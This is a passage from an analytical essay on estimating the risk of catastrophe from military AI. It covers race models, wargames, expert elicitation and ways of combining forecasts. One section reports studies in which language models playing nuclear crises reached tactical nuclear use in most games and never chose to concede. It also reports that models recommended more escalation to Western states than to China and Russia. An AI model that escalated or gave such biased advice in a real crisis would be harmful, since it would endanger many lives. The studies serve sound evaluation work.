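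Inspectors would add to the danger in the 2013 model but reduce it in the 2026 one. In the newer model, a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build up a lead before its rival can react, which makes cheating more attractive. In the middle region, as long as the hazard has a low enough ceiling, restraint survives only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators working inside the firms would help. The newer model seems closer to the truth for an arms agreement meant to last for years, because governments do react to what inspectors find. The older one may fit a final sprint, in which nobody has time to react.

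However, greater danger does not necessarily encourage restraint. In another race model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all players equally, whoever wins, so its size does not affect any player's choice between moving first and waiting. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because, in their model, a leader who pauses reduces the danger.

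### Why an equilibrium is not a forecast

An equilibrium describes what players would do if the payoffs were as assumed and everyone acted on them consistently. Fudenberg and Koh model the players as firms that maximise profit, and think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government has ministries that disagree, elections or party congresses, and aims that a profit function can't represent.

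Even if every assumption held, the model might not determine which outcome to expect. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, two equally capable firms start level with safety research. The chance of disaster is zero if they restrain themselves, but if they race, the model's formula gives an 80% chance of disaster within one unit of the model's time. The technology and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, which a forecaster has to judge from outside the model.

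In the models, the danger of a race can affect how likely rivals are to race, a link that the illustrative tree leaves out. Raising the racing hazard to 4% a year gave a total of 15.5%, but this assumed that the probability of a race stayed at 45%. If rivals who knew of such a danger were half as likely to race, and the other two paths grew in proportion, the total would be 8.2%. If the danger deterred nobody, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the total would stay at 15.5%. A forecaster who raises the hazard therefore has to consider whether the leaders in question would know about the danger and believe it, and then re-estimate the probability of a race.

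## What wargames and simulations can add

A game-theoretic model needs assumptions about what leaders want and what they expect of each other. In a wargame, people play the leaders, and the organisers record the players' choices. The game has a starting situation, players who act for governments, armies or companies, and rules or an umpire to decide the result of each move.

If 50 groups play the same crisis and ten of them use nuclear weapons, the resulting 20% is a conditional probability and shouldn't go straight into a forecast. It depends on many conditions, including that the crisis has already begun, that the players have only the options the designers thought of, and that the people deciding are whoever agreed to play.

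Designers start wargames in a dangerous situation because a game in which nothing happens would be of little use. To get a yearly risk, the forecaster has to multiply the game's result by the yearly chance of such a crisis, which the game cannot provide. If that chance is 2%, the value Barrett and colleagues thought most likely, the 20% becomes 0.4% a year.

Players in a wargame lose nothing if their imaginary country is destroyed. Some may escalate out of curiosity, while others may be more careful than a real leader because their colleagues are watching, so it is hard to know which way to correct the results. Playing more games does not help with this, or with any other error that all the games share. For example, if the rules make it too easy to steal secrets, there will be too much theft in every game.

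### Forty-three games of an AI race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team picks up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, and may keep some secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The chart ends with "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

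| What happened | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| States raced through companies that they backed | In most games |
| States competed directly, which often required nationalising companies | In a large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | In few, and defections were common |
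| Players used nuclear weapons | In a few |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The table has words instead of counts because Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report their results in words. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and on reports to some of the clients.

If "few" means four games, players reached an agreement in 9% of all games, not far from the 3 to 6% that historical counts gave for cooperative control. The similarity would be a coincidence, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The facilitator could also secretly ask each party to a treaty, every two years of game time, whether it wanted to cheat. Real governments can cheat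 too, but they aren't regularly offered the chance.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and in at least 25 games more than half of them worked on AI development or governance or were training to. The paper also leaves out games played under rules introduced in 2023, which added a chart of policies for governing AI. It would be useful to know whether players cooperated more when they had that chart.

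The last row of the table is the most striking because many of these players knew about the dangers of AI and the facilitator nearly always offered them the choice to wait. But unlike real history, the game has a final turn, and a team that waits on that turn gives up its chance to win.

The games are more useful for identifying how a disaster could happen than for estimating how likely it is. One possibility is a preventive war, in which the side losing the race attacks before the winner can deploy its AI. The facilitators also came to think that rivals need a credible promise that whoever wins will leave the others independent. A forecaster could add that promise as a condition for cooperative control and estimate its probability from other sources.

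### Nuclear crises played by language models

Experts are expensive and seldom free for a whole day, so researchers have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots, as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

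The results include two different 95% figures, so "95% went nuclear" could refer to either. In 95% of the games, both sides used nuclear signalling, which covers steps short of an attack, such as alerts and posturing. In 95% of the games, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

| Level reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
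| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Three instances in all | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures per game are higher than those for most of the models because a game counts if either side crosses a threshold. Two of the three instances of full nuclear war were accidents. The game's rules sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and both times GPT-5.2 had chosen something less violent than full nuclear war. In the third instance, Gemini chose it deliberately.

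Tactical nuclear use occurred in 20 of 21 games, which gives a standard 95% interval of 76% to almost 100%. That interval covers only random variation within this set-up, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory wins the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended scenarios and every time in scenarios with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also had their own storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

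History also makes it very hard to read the 95% as a forecast for human leaders. Nuclear-armed rivals came through the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American alert of 1973 and the Kargil war of 1999 without using a nuclear weapon. If each crisis had a 95% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all three would have been 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Payne replies that the record is short and may make the taboo on nuclear weapons look stronger than it is. This is a fair point if the chance per crisis is 5 or 10%, but 95% is too high to fit even a record this short.

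The results are better evidence about the models themselves, which matters if armies start asking them for advice. Across more than 600 choices, no model took any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. The most peaceful choice any of them made was to return to the starting line. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as Payne expected. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

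In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put a single model in charge of all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. They tried five models and three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. Military capacity rose with every model in every situation, including the neutral one, which began without an attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. For GPT-3.5 in the neutral situation, nuclear attacks were only 0.21% of actions, but they averaged 1.2 per run because each run contained hundreds of actions. Comparing such studies therefore requires knowing whether they count actions, players or games.

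Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on how they wrote the instructions. They also note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

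A model's recommendations can also depend on which country it is advising. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested eight models on foreign policy decisions in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. All eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A forecaster who tested only a model's advice to Washington would therefore overestimate how much escalation it would recommend to Beijing.

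A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, accepts most of these complaints but argues that the comparison should be with human players, who are also idiosyncratic. That comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between the two kinds of player, but it doesn't provide a way to derive a probability from either kind's choices.

### Comparing two groups of games

Some of these problems matter less when researchers compare two groups of games that differ in only one respect, called the treatment. If the crisis is unrealistically tense, it is equally tense for both groups, so the difference in their outcomes may still be informative.

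In early 2023, CSIS ran the crisis games behind *Algorithmic Stability* with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. It varied how much the players knew about the rival power's use of AI. Theorists disagree about whether knowing more about a rival's AI lowers the danger, which makes the question a good subject for an experiment.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, used a ranking instead. Workshop participants imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked NATO's possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it unacceptable for NATO to set off a nuclear weapon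 over its own territory to disable the drones' electronics.

A ranking doesn't show whether the second choice was nearly as popular as the first or hardly considered. The Atlantic Council also concludes that military AI does not make the use of such nuclear weapons more likely. The ranking alone cannot establish this, because every participant faced an attack with AI. Testing it would have required a second group to face the same attack without AI.

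### From a game to a real-world rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers escalate in 20% of games without an AI adviser and in 30% with one, and that the real-world chance of escalation without an adviser is 1%. There are at least three ways to use the game results to estimate the real-world chance with an adviser.

| What the forecaster carries over | In the games | Real-world chance with an adviser |
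| --- | --- | --- |
| The difference | 10 percentage points | 11% |
| The ratio of the probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| The odds ratio | 1.71 | 1.7% |

Adding 10 points to a rate of 1% makes little sense, because the games began in a situation where escalation was already 20 times as likely. The ratio of the probabilities works for small rates but breaks down for large ones, since 1.5 times 80% is 120%. Researchers therefore often use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

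- without an adviser, 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- with an adviser, 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- odds ratio, 0.429 / 0.25 = 1.71

A real-world chance of 1% means odds of 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 0.0173, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.0173 / 1.0173, or 1.7%. The result always stays below 100%, but the calculation assumes that the adviser multiplies the odds by the same amount in a real crisis as in the game, which the arithmetic cannot establish.

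With 100 games in each group, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, so the 1.7% could be anything from 0.9% to 3.2%, and the adviser might have no effect. Researchers would need about 290 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, so researchers are unlikely to run 580 games with generals. Language models could play that many fairly cheaply, but the games would then measure the adviser's effect on language models, which may differ from its effect on generals.

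The same odds ratio can be applied to the illustrative tree, where every input is also invented. If only racing armies used such advisers, the hazard under arms racing would rise from 0.4% to 0.68% a year, and the total risk over ten years from 2.2% to 3.4%. This also assumes that the adviser raises the odds of catastrophe by the same factor as the odds of escalation.

Before accepting a transfer of this kind, a reader should check several things:

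- Did the researchers assign players to the groups at random? If officers chose for themselves, the bolder ones may have asked for the adviser.
- Do the game and the base rate count the same event? More alerts need not mean more nuclear strikes, let alone a catastrophe.
- Is the base rate per crisis or per year? A game that starts in a crisis can change only the rate per crisis. The treatment might also make crises more or less common, which such a game cannot show.
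- Does the base rate already include the treatment? If it comes from years in which armies had AI advisers, the calculation counts their effect twice.
- Do the rules reward escalation? If they do, an adviser that simply helps people play well will seem to make them aggressive.
- Would the real decision-makers behave like the players? Students, retired officials and language models may each respond to an adviser in their own way.
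- Does the effect appear again in a different crisis written by a different team? With language models, it should also survive a rewording of the instructions.

A forecaster who still doubts that the effect transfers can include that doubt in her estimate. If she gives a 40% chance that it transfers in full and a 60% chance that it does not transfer at all, her estimate is 0.4 × 1.7% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 1.3%. More games with the same players and rules would narrow the interval around the odds ratio, but she would have no reason to change the 40%.

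## Asking experts and combining their answers

Most probabilities in a study of military AI are judgements, including the 40% chance that a wargame's result carries over to the real world. Other people may know things the forecaster doesn't, so she should ask them. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people. The organiser chooses a panel, collects first estimates in private, has the panellists exchange reasons, collects revised estimates and combines them.

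The closest large example is a survey about nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

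### Choosing the panel

The gap between the two groups is fivefold, so the result depends a lot on whom the organiser invites. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional organisations. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience (five years, or two years and a relevant graduate degree), and 110 finished the first survey. To get a range of opinion, the organisers asked prospective panellists to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They paid participants $525 on average, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

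Very few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A military AI panel with the same gap would judge Chinese and Russian intentions with hardly any Chinese or Russian members.

Experts also choose whether to join a forecasting panel and whether to stay, which can skew the results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the nuclear survey with the Open Nuclear Network, held a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the comments on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the report's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. The first reader suspected that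 experts who spend months on such a contest are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more worried about extinction. He suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Nobody has shown that he is right, but the test would be worth running for military AI, where most members of any expert panel would be people who work on its dangers for a living.

Such a panel needs expertise in how AI systems fail, how officers use them and how governments negotiate. Few people know all three, so the organiser could let panellists answer only the questions in their own fields. The organiser should also report experts and superforecasters separately, because if 110 of one are pooled with 41 of the other, the overall median will mostly reflect the larger group.

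### First estimates in private

Panellists should write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, because the first number spoken tends to pull the others towards it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops in which thirty-six experts judged how crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. They estimated the probability of steps such as a nuclear alert and a first nuclear strike, then discussed how each step might happen, still without revealing their numbers. They could revise their estimates until they handed them in.

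The workshops also show why a question needs an end date. The definitions of the steps had none, and the organisers told anyone who asked to consider the whole crisis. Nuclear experts expected a war to unfold quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. Forecasters mostly expected slower events and would have lowered theirs with that limit, so the two groups were partly answering different questions.

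Asking for percentages or odds can affect the answers. In a survey of the public for the 2022 tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put it about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected a smaller one among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the matter replied that even a thousandfold effect on superforecasters would change the picture completely. Commenters also disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples printed beside it lowered the answers. An organiser can test whether the format affects her own panel by giving each version to half of it.

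### A break in relations, with and without an invasion

Tversky and Kahneman showed in a 1983 article that adding a plausible detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability when it should lower them. Their subjects included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

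The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both, more than three times as high. The same forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines such a drop already thinks of prices.

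They attribute the error to people finding it easier to judge how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland than how likely both events are together. The conditional probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the joint probability.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. But the error also appears when one person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group.

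The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that such errors disappear when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the dispute. An organiser can apply his suggestion by asking in how many of 1,000 worlds like ours a war would break out. The question is odd for an event that can happen only once, but it reminds people that the worlds with both an invasion and a break are a subset of the worlds with a break.

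The organiser can test whether her own panel makes the error by splitting it at random. One half estimates the probability of a military AI catastrophe by the end of 2040, and the other half estimates the probability of one by then that begins with a false alarm during a crisis over Taiwan. If the second half gives the higher number, the added detail is inflating their answers. With 20 people in each half, though, she would detect only a large effect.

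### Splitting an event into parts

In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description such as "anything else" usually gets less support than its parts would get if the questionnaire named them.

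In an invented example, a panellist's support is 1 for cooperative control, 2 for limited competition and 2 for arms racing. If she judges all three together, she gives them 20%, 40% and 40%. Now suppose that three panellists with these same views each judge a different path against "anything else", and that each gives this phrase only three-quarters of the combined support for the two paths it covers. Cooperative control then gets 1 / (1 + 0.75 × 4), or 25%, and the other two get 2 / (2 + 0.75 × 3), or 47% each. The total is 119%, even though the panellists hold the same views.

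Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave these three diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

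In a second test, 52 experienced physicians each judged one possible outcome for a man with a heart attack. The averages were

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living more than ten years

Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die there, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

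Asking only two-way questions makes the answers add up to 100%, but panellists still give a higher probability to whichever path the questionnaire singles out first. In the invented example, the panellist gives control 25% and "anything but control" 75%, although she would give control only 20% if she saw all three paths. The organiser can reveal this effect by having half the panel first judge control against the rest, and the other half first judge racing against the rest.

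Naming the parts of a category can make an estimate better or worse. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors with the short list probably gave "none of the above" too low a probability. In the heart attack case, the answers were plainly too high. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities that are about equally specific. For military AI, that means never asking forecasters to compare a detailed route to war with a vague "no catastrophe".

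The wording can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the researchers mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they named four more serious possibilities as well, 32% did. A minister reading a briefing that lists five ways a war could start may likewise pay more for early warning than one whose briefing just says "war".

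Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a problem with using detailed scenarios. After specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more prone to this error than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, even though foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research.

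A team that has spent months writing vivid scenarios is in a poor position to put probabilities on them. It could instead collect estimates from people who have read only the resolution criteria, then show them the scenarios and ask again. If their estimates rise for every scenario, the panellists should see their totals and bring them back to 100% themselves. An organiser who rescales the numbers for them assumes that reading the scenarios raised every estimate by the same factor.

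### Exchanging reasons

The oldest formal way to exchange reasons is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the early 1950s. Panellists answer anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, and the panellists answer again, usually for two or more further rounds. In the first study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 but moved much closer together in later rounds.

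Anonymity suits expert panels on military AI because an officer can disagree with a general without being identified. But agreement alone does not show that a panel has learned anything, since some people move towards the middle because they have read a good argument and others because they are uncomfortable giving an estimate far from the rest. A facilitator should ask everyone who changes an estimate which fact or argument led them to change it.

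The 2022 tournament showed how little discussion may change forecasters' views. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which 169 forecasters were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons that improved other people's forecasts. (It lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably reversed, since 88 superforecasters answered the question on nuclear war.) *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other's views after four months of discussion.

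Participants who commented on the institute's announcement offered mundane explanations. Their teams had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. One participant waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and he found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow. Another had wanted to set up calls because he had never changed his mind in a slow comment thread. Teams of three to five people who talk to one another might do better, but they might not, because forecasts about the year 2100 could not be checked during the tournament.

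Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshops talked with one another, but their estimates still differed enormously. For one crisis with China, their probabilities of a nuclear attack on an American state spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, such an attack would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The estimates did not depend on participants' fields of expertise.

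In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain the course of a crisis would be, but they answered the questionnaire with much more confidence. It allowed sixteen routes to an attack on an American state, and participants on average gave a 70 to 75% chance that such an attack, if it came, would follow the route they thought most likely. In every scenario, they chose at least five different routes between them as the most likely. Many of them had probably given too low a chance to routes they hadn't thought about, which is the error that an "other" branch is meant to correct. The organisers presented their analysis only after everyone had submitted their answers. If participants had seen it before their last revision, some might have noticed that their numbers didn't match what they had said in discussion.

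### What the panels expect

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 times the threshold of one million deaths in the sample criteria for military AI.

| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
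| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(In the nuclear and AI rows, the experts are those who specialise in that risk.)

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks, about eight to one for AI and seven to one for nuclear war. Only about a dozen nuclear experts took part, so replacing two or three of them could have changed their median substantially.

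People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be a more general disagreement about how fragile the world is. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records could not settle the disagreement either.

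None of these numbers can be used as the probability for the catastrophe branch of the tree, because the AI rows cover all AI, not just military AI, and the nuclear rows also include wars in which AI plays no part.

The later survey by Williams and colleagues has the more useful design, because it asked about events by 2030 that might change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by then and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. If one person held both views, her risk without an invasion would have to be

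(5% − 0.25 × 10%) / 0.75 = 3.3%

so futures with an invasion would hold half of her total risk. Violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but experts gave it only a 5% chance. It would account for 0.05 × 15%, or 0.75 of the 5 percentage points. Medians of different questions need not fit together this neatly, but every panellist could do the sum for herself.

The panel also judged six general policies, including one close to cooperative control. Under that policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would write a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and agree to a moratorium on high-risk models there. The two favourites were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews by each state of its safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk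 by 25%, the reviews by 20%, and all six policies together by half. If the effects multiply, the two favourites would leave 60% of the risk (0.75 × 0.8), so the other four, including the AI policy, would together have to remove only a sixth of that to reach 50%.

Williams and colleagues told panellists to count only the effects of a policy itself, so they had to ignore that rivals who sign an agreement are probably on better terms already. The illustrative tree needs the ordinary conditional probability, which includes the effect of those better terms. A forecaster who applied the panel's reduction to the cooperative control branch would therefore make that branch look more dangerous than the panel believes it is.

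The experts' 5% risk from mid-2024 to the end of 2044 is about 0.25% a year. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree gave a median of 0.9% a year for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia alone. Both estimates could be right only if most such launches killed fewer than 10 million people, which seems unlikely. Either the experts' estimate is too low or the fault tree's is too high. I would first check the fault tree's one-in-three chance that a leader launches, since it comes from a single incident.

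Nobody can check the long-range answers for years, so both projects also had people predict what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring in the nuclear survey. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasts made this way were as accurate as forecasts rewarded for matching actual outcomes. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophe. But the method rewards people for knowing a group's opinion, and the whole group could be wrong on a subject as new as military AI.

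### Giving some people more weight

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below her low value about once, between low and middle about nine times, between middle and high about nine times, and above her high value about once. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as she did.

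| Invented expert | Truth below low / low to middle / middle to high / above high | Calibration score | Share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | 1.0 | 90.5% |
| B | 3 / 7 / 7 / 3 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| C | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The shares assume that all three experts give equally narrow ranges. If the ranges differ in width, Cooke's method multiplies each expert's score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges. It can also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Weights decrease sharply as calibration worsens. The truth fell outside B's range on six of the 20 questions and outside A's on two, so B has about a tenth of A's influence.

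For military AI, the method suits quantities such as the size of a drone budget in 2035 or the minutes an operator needs to check an alarm. The test questions could come from budgets and exercises that the experts haven't seen. Test questions about how leaders will behave are much harder to write, and an expert who does well on budget questions may know nothing about how leaders make decisions.

Tournaments give weight to people with a record of forecasting real events accurately, and open platforms let anyone join and revise their forecasts at any time.

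| Method | Best use for military AI | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Questions on which officials will speak only anonymously | Panellists may agree because they feel pressure to |
| Cooke's model | Budgets, numbers of weapons, reaction times | Test questions may not resemble the real one |
| Tournament | Treaties, tests and incidents due within a few years | The most important questions resolve too late |
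| Open platform | Questions whose answers change with the news | Few people forecast narrow questions, and officials can't use secrets there |

Fewer than a hundred people forecast each of Metaculus's questions on a government AI project, but a defence ministry could pay for more forecasters. The ministry could ask, for example, whether the United States and China will both publish the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement by a given date. A platform would also show how forecasts changed after each summit, which a panel surveyed once a year would miss.

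Language models can also serve as forecasters. They are cheap, remain available throughout a study, and can quickly answer a hundred wordings of the same question. However, fifty answers from one model are much less informative than answers from fifty people, because they come from the same training and so share most of their errors. An organiser who wants to weight a model by its record should test it on events that occurred after its training ended, since the test may otherwise measure recall instead of forecasting skill. She should also vary the wording of the questions, as with models that play wargames.

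### Turning the answers into one number

Suppose four panellists estimate the risk of catastrophe over ten years of arms racing at 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The real estimates from the workshops were much more spread out. There are three common ways to combine these four estimates.

The mean is 23.1% / 4, or 5.8%. The median, with an even number of panellists, is halfway between the two in the middle, or 1.5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser turns each probability into odds, multiplies the four together and takes the fourth root:

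(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.020408 × 0.25)^¼ = 0.0151

Converting that back gives 0.0151 / 1.0151, or 1.5%.

In the illustrative tree, arms racing has a probability of 45%, and the other two paths contribute 0.45 percentage points to the total risk. The total is 3.0% if the organiser uses the mean of the panellists' estimates and 1.1% if the organiser uses the median. Choosing the mean over the median therefore almost triples the estimated risk, even though the panellists' views are the same in both cases.

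The mean is right if the organiser thinks that one of the four panellists understands the matter and that each has a one-in-four chance of being that person. The 20% estimate contributes 5 of the mean's 5.8 percentage points, and if that panellist had said 40%, the mean would have been 10.8%. One careless answer can therefore change the mean a lot, but the mean is also the only one of the three methods that gives much weight to a high estimate from a single well-informed panellist.

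The median protects against careless or strategic answers. The Carnegie Endowment mostly used it because the workshop estimates spanned many orders of magnitude. Using the median, however, treats an answer's distance from the middle as uninformative. If the panellist at 20% had said 90%, even with excellent reasons, the median would have been the same.

The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a reading of the same evidence and gives equal weight to equal ratios of odds. If some event should make everyone double their odds, the organiser gets the same result whether the panellists revise their answers before she combines them or she revises the combined answer. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, she gets 9.9% the first way and 10.9% the second.

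The geometric mean of odds is too sensitive to very small numbers. If the first panellist had said one in ten billion instead of 0.1%, it would have fallen from 1.5% to 0.03%, while the mean and the median would hardly have moved. If she had said zero, the result would have been zero, whatever the others said. The workshop participants who gave probabilities near 10⁻¹⁵ probably meant only "don't worry about it", but under this method their answers would outweigh everyone else's.

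Readers can't always tell which formula produced a published figure. Williams and colleagues cite a 2015 poll in which 50 security experts estimated the probability of a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War. They give the result as 5% in their text and 6.8% in their table, probably because one is the median and the other the mean.

All three methods produce a number between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right number can lie outside that range when panellists know different things. Suppose two analysts start from a base rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. One has read a secret report on a rival's drones, the other a secret report on its warning system, and each report independently doubles the odds. Both analysts say 2%, but someone who had read both reports would double the odds twice and say 3.9%.

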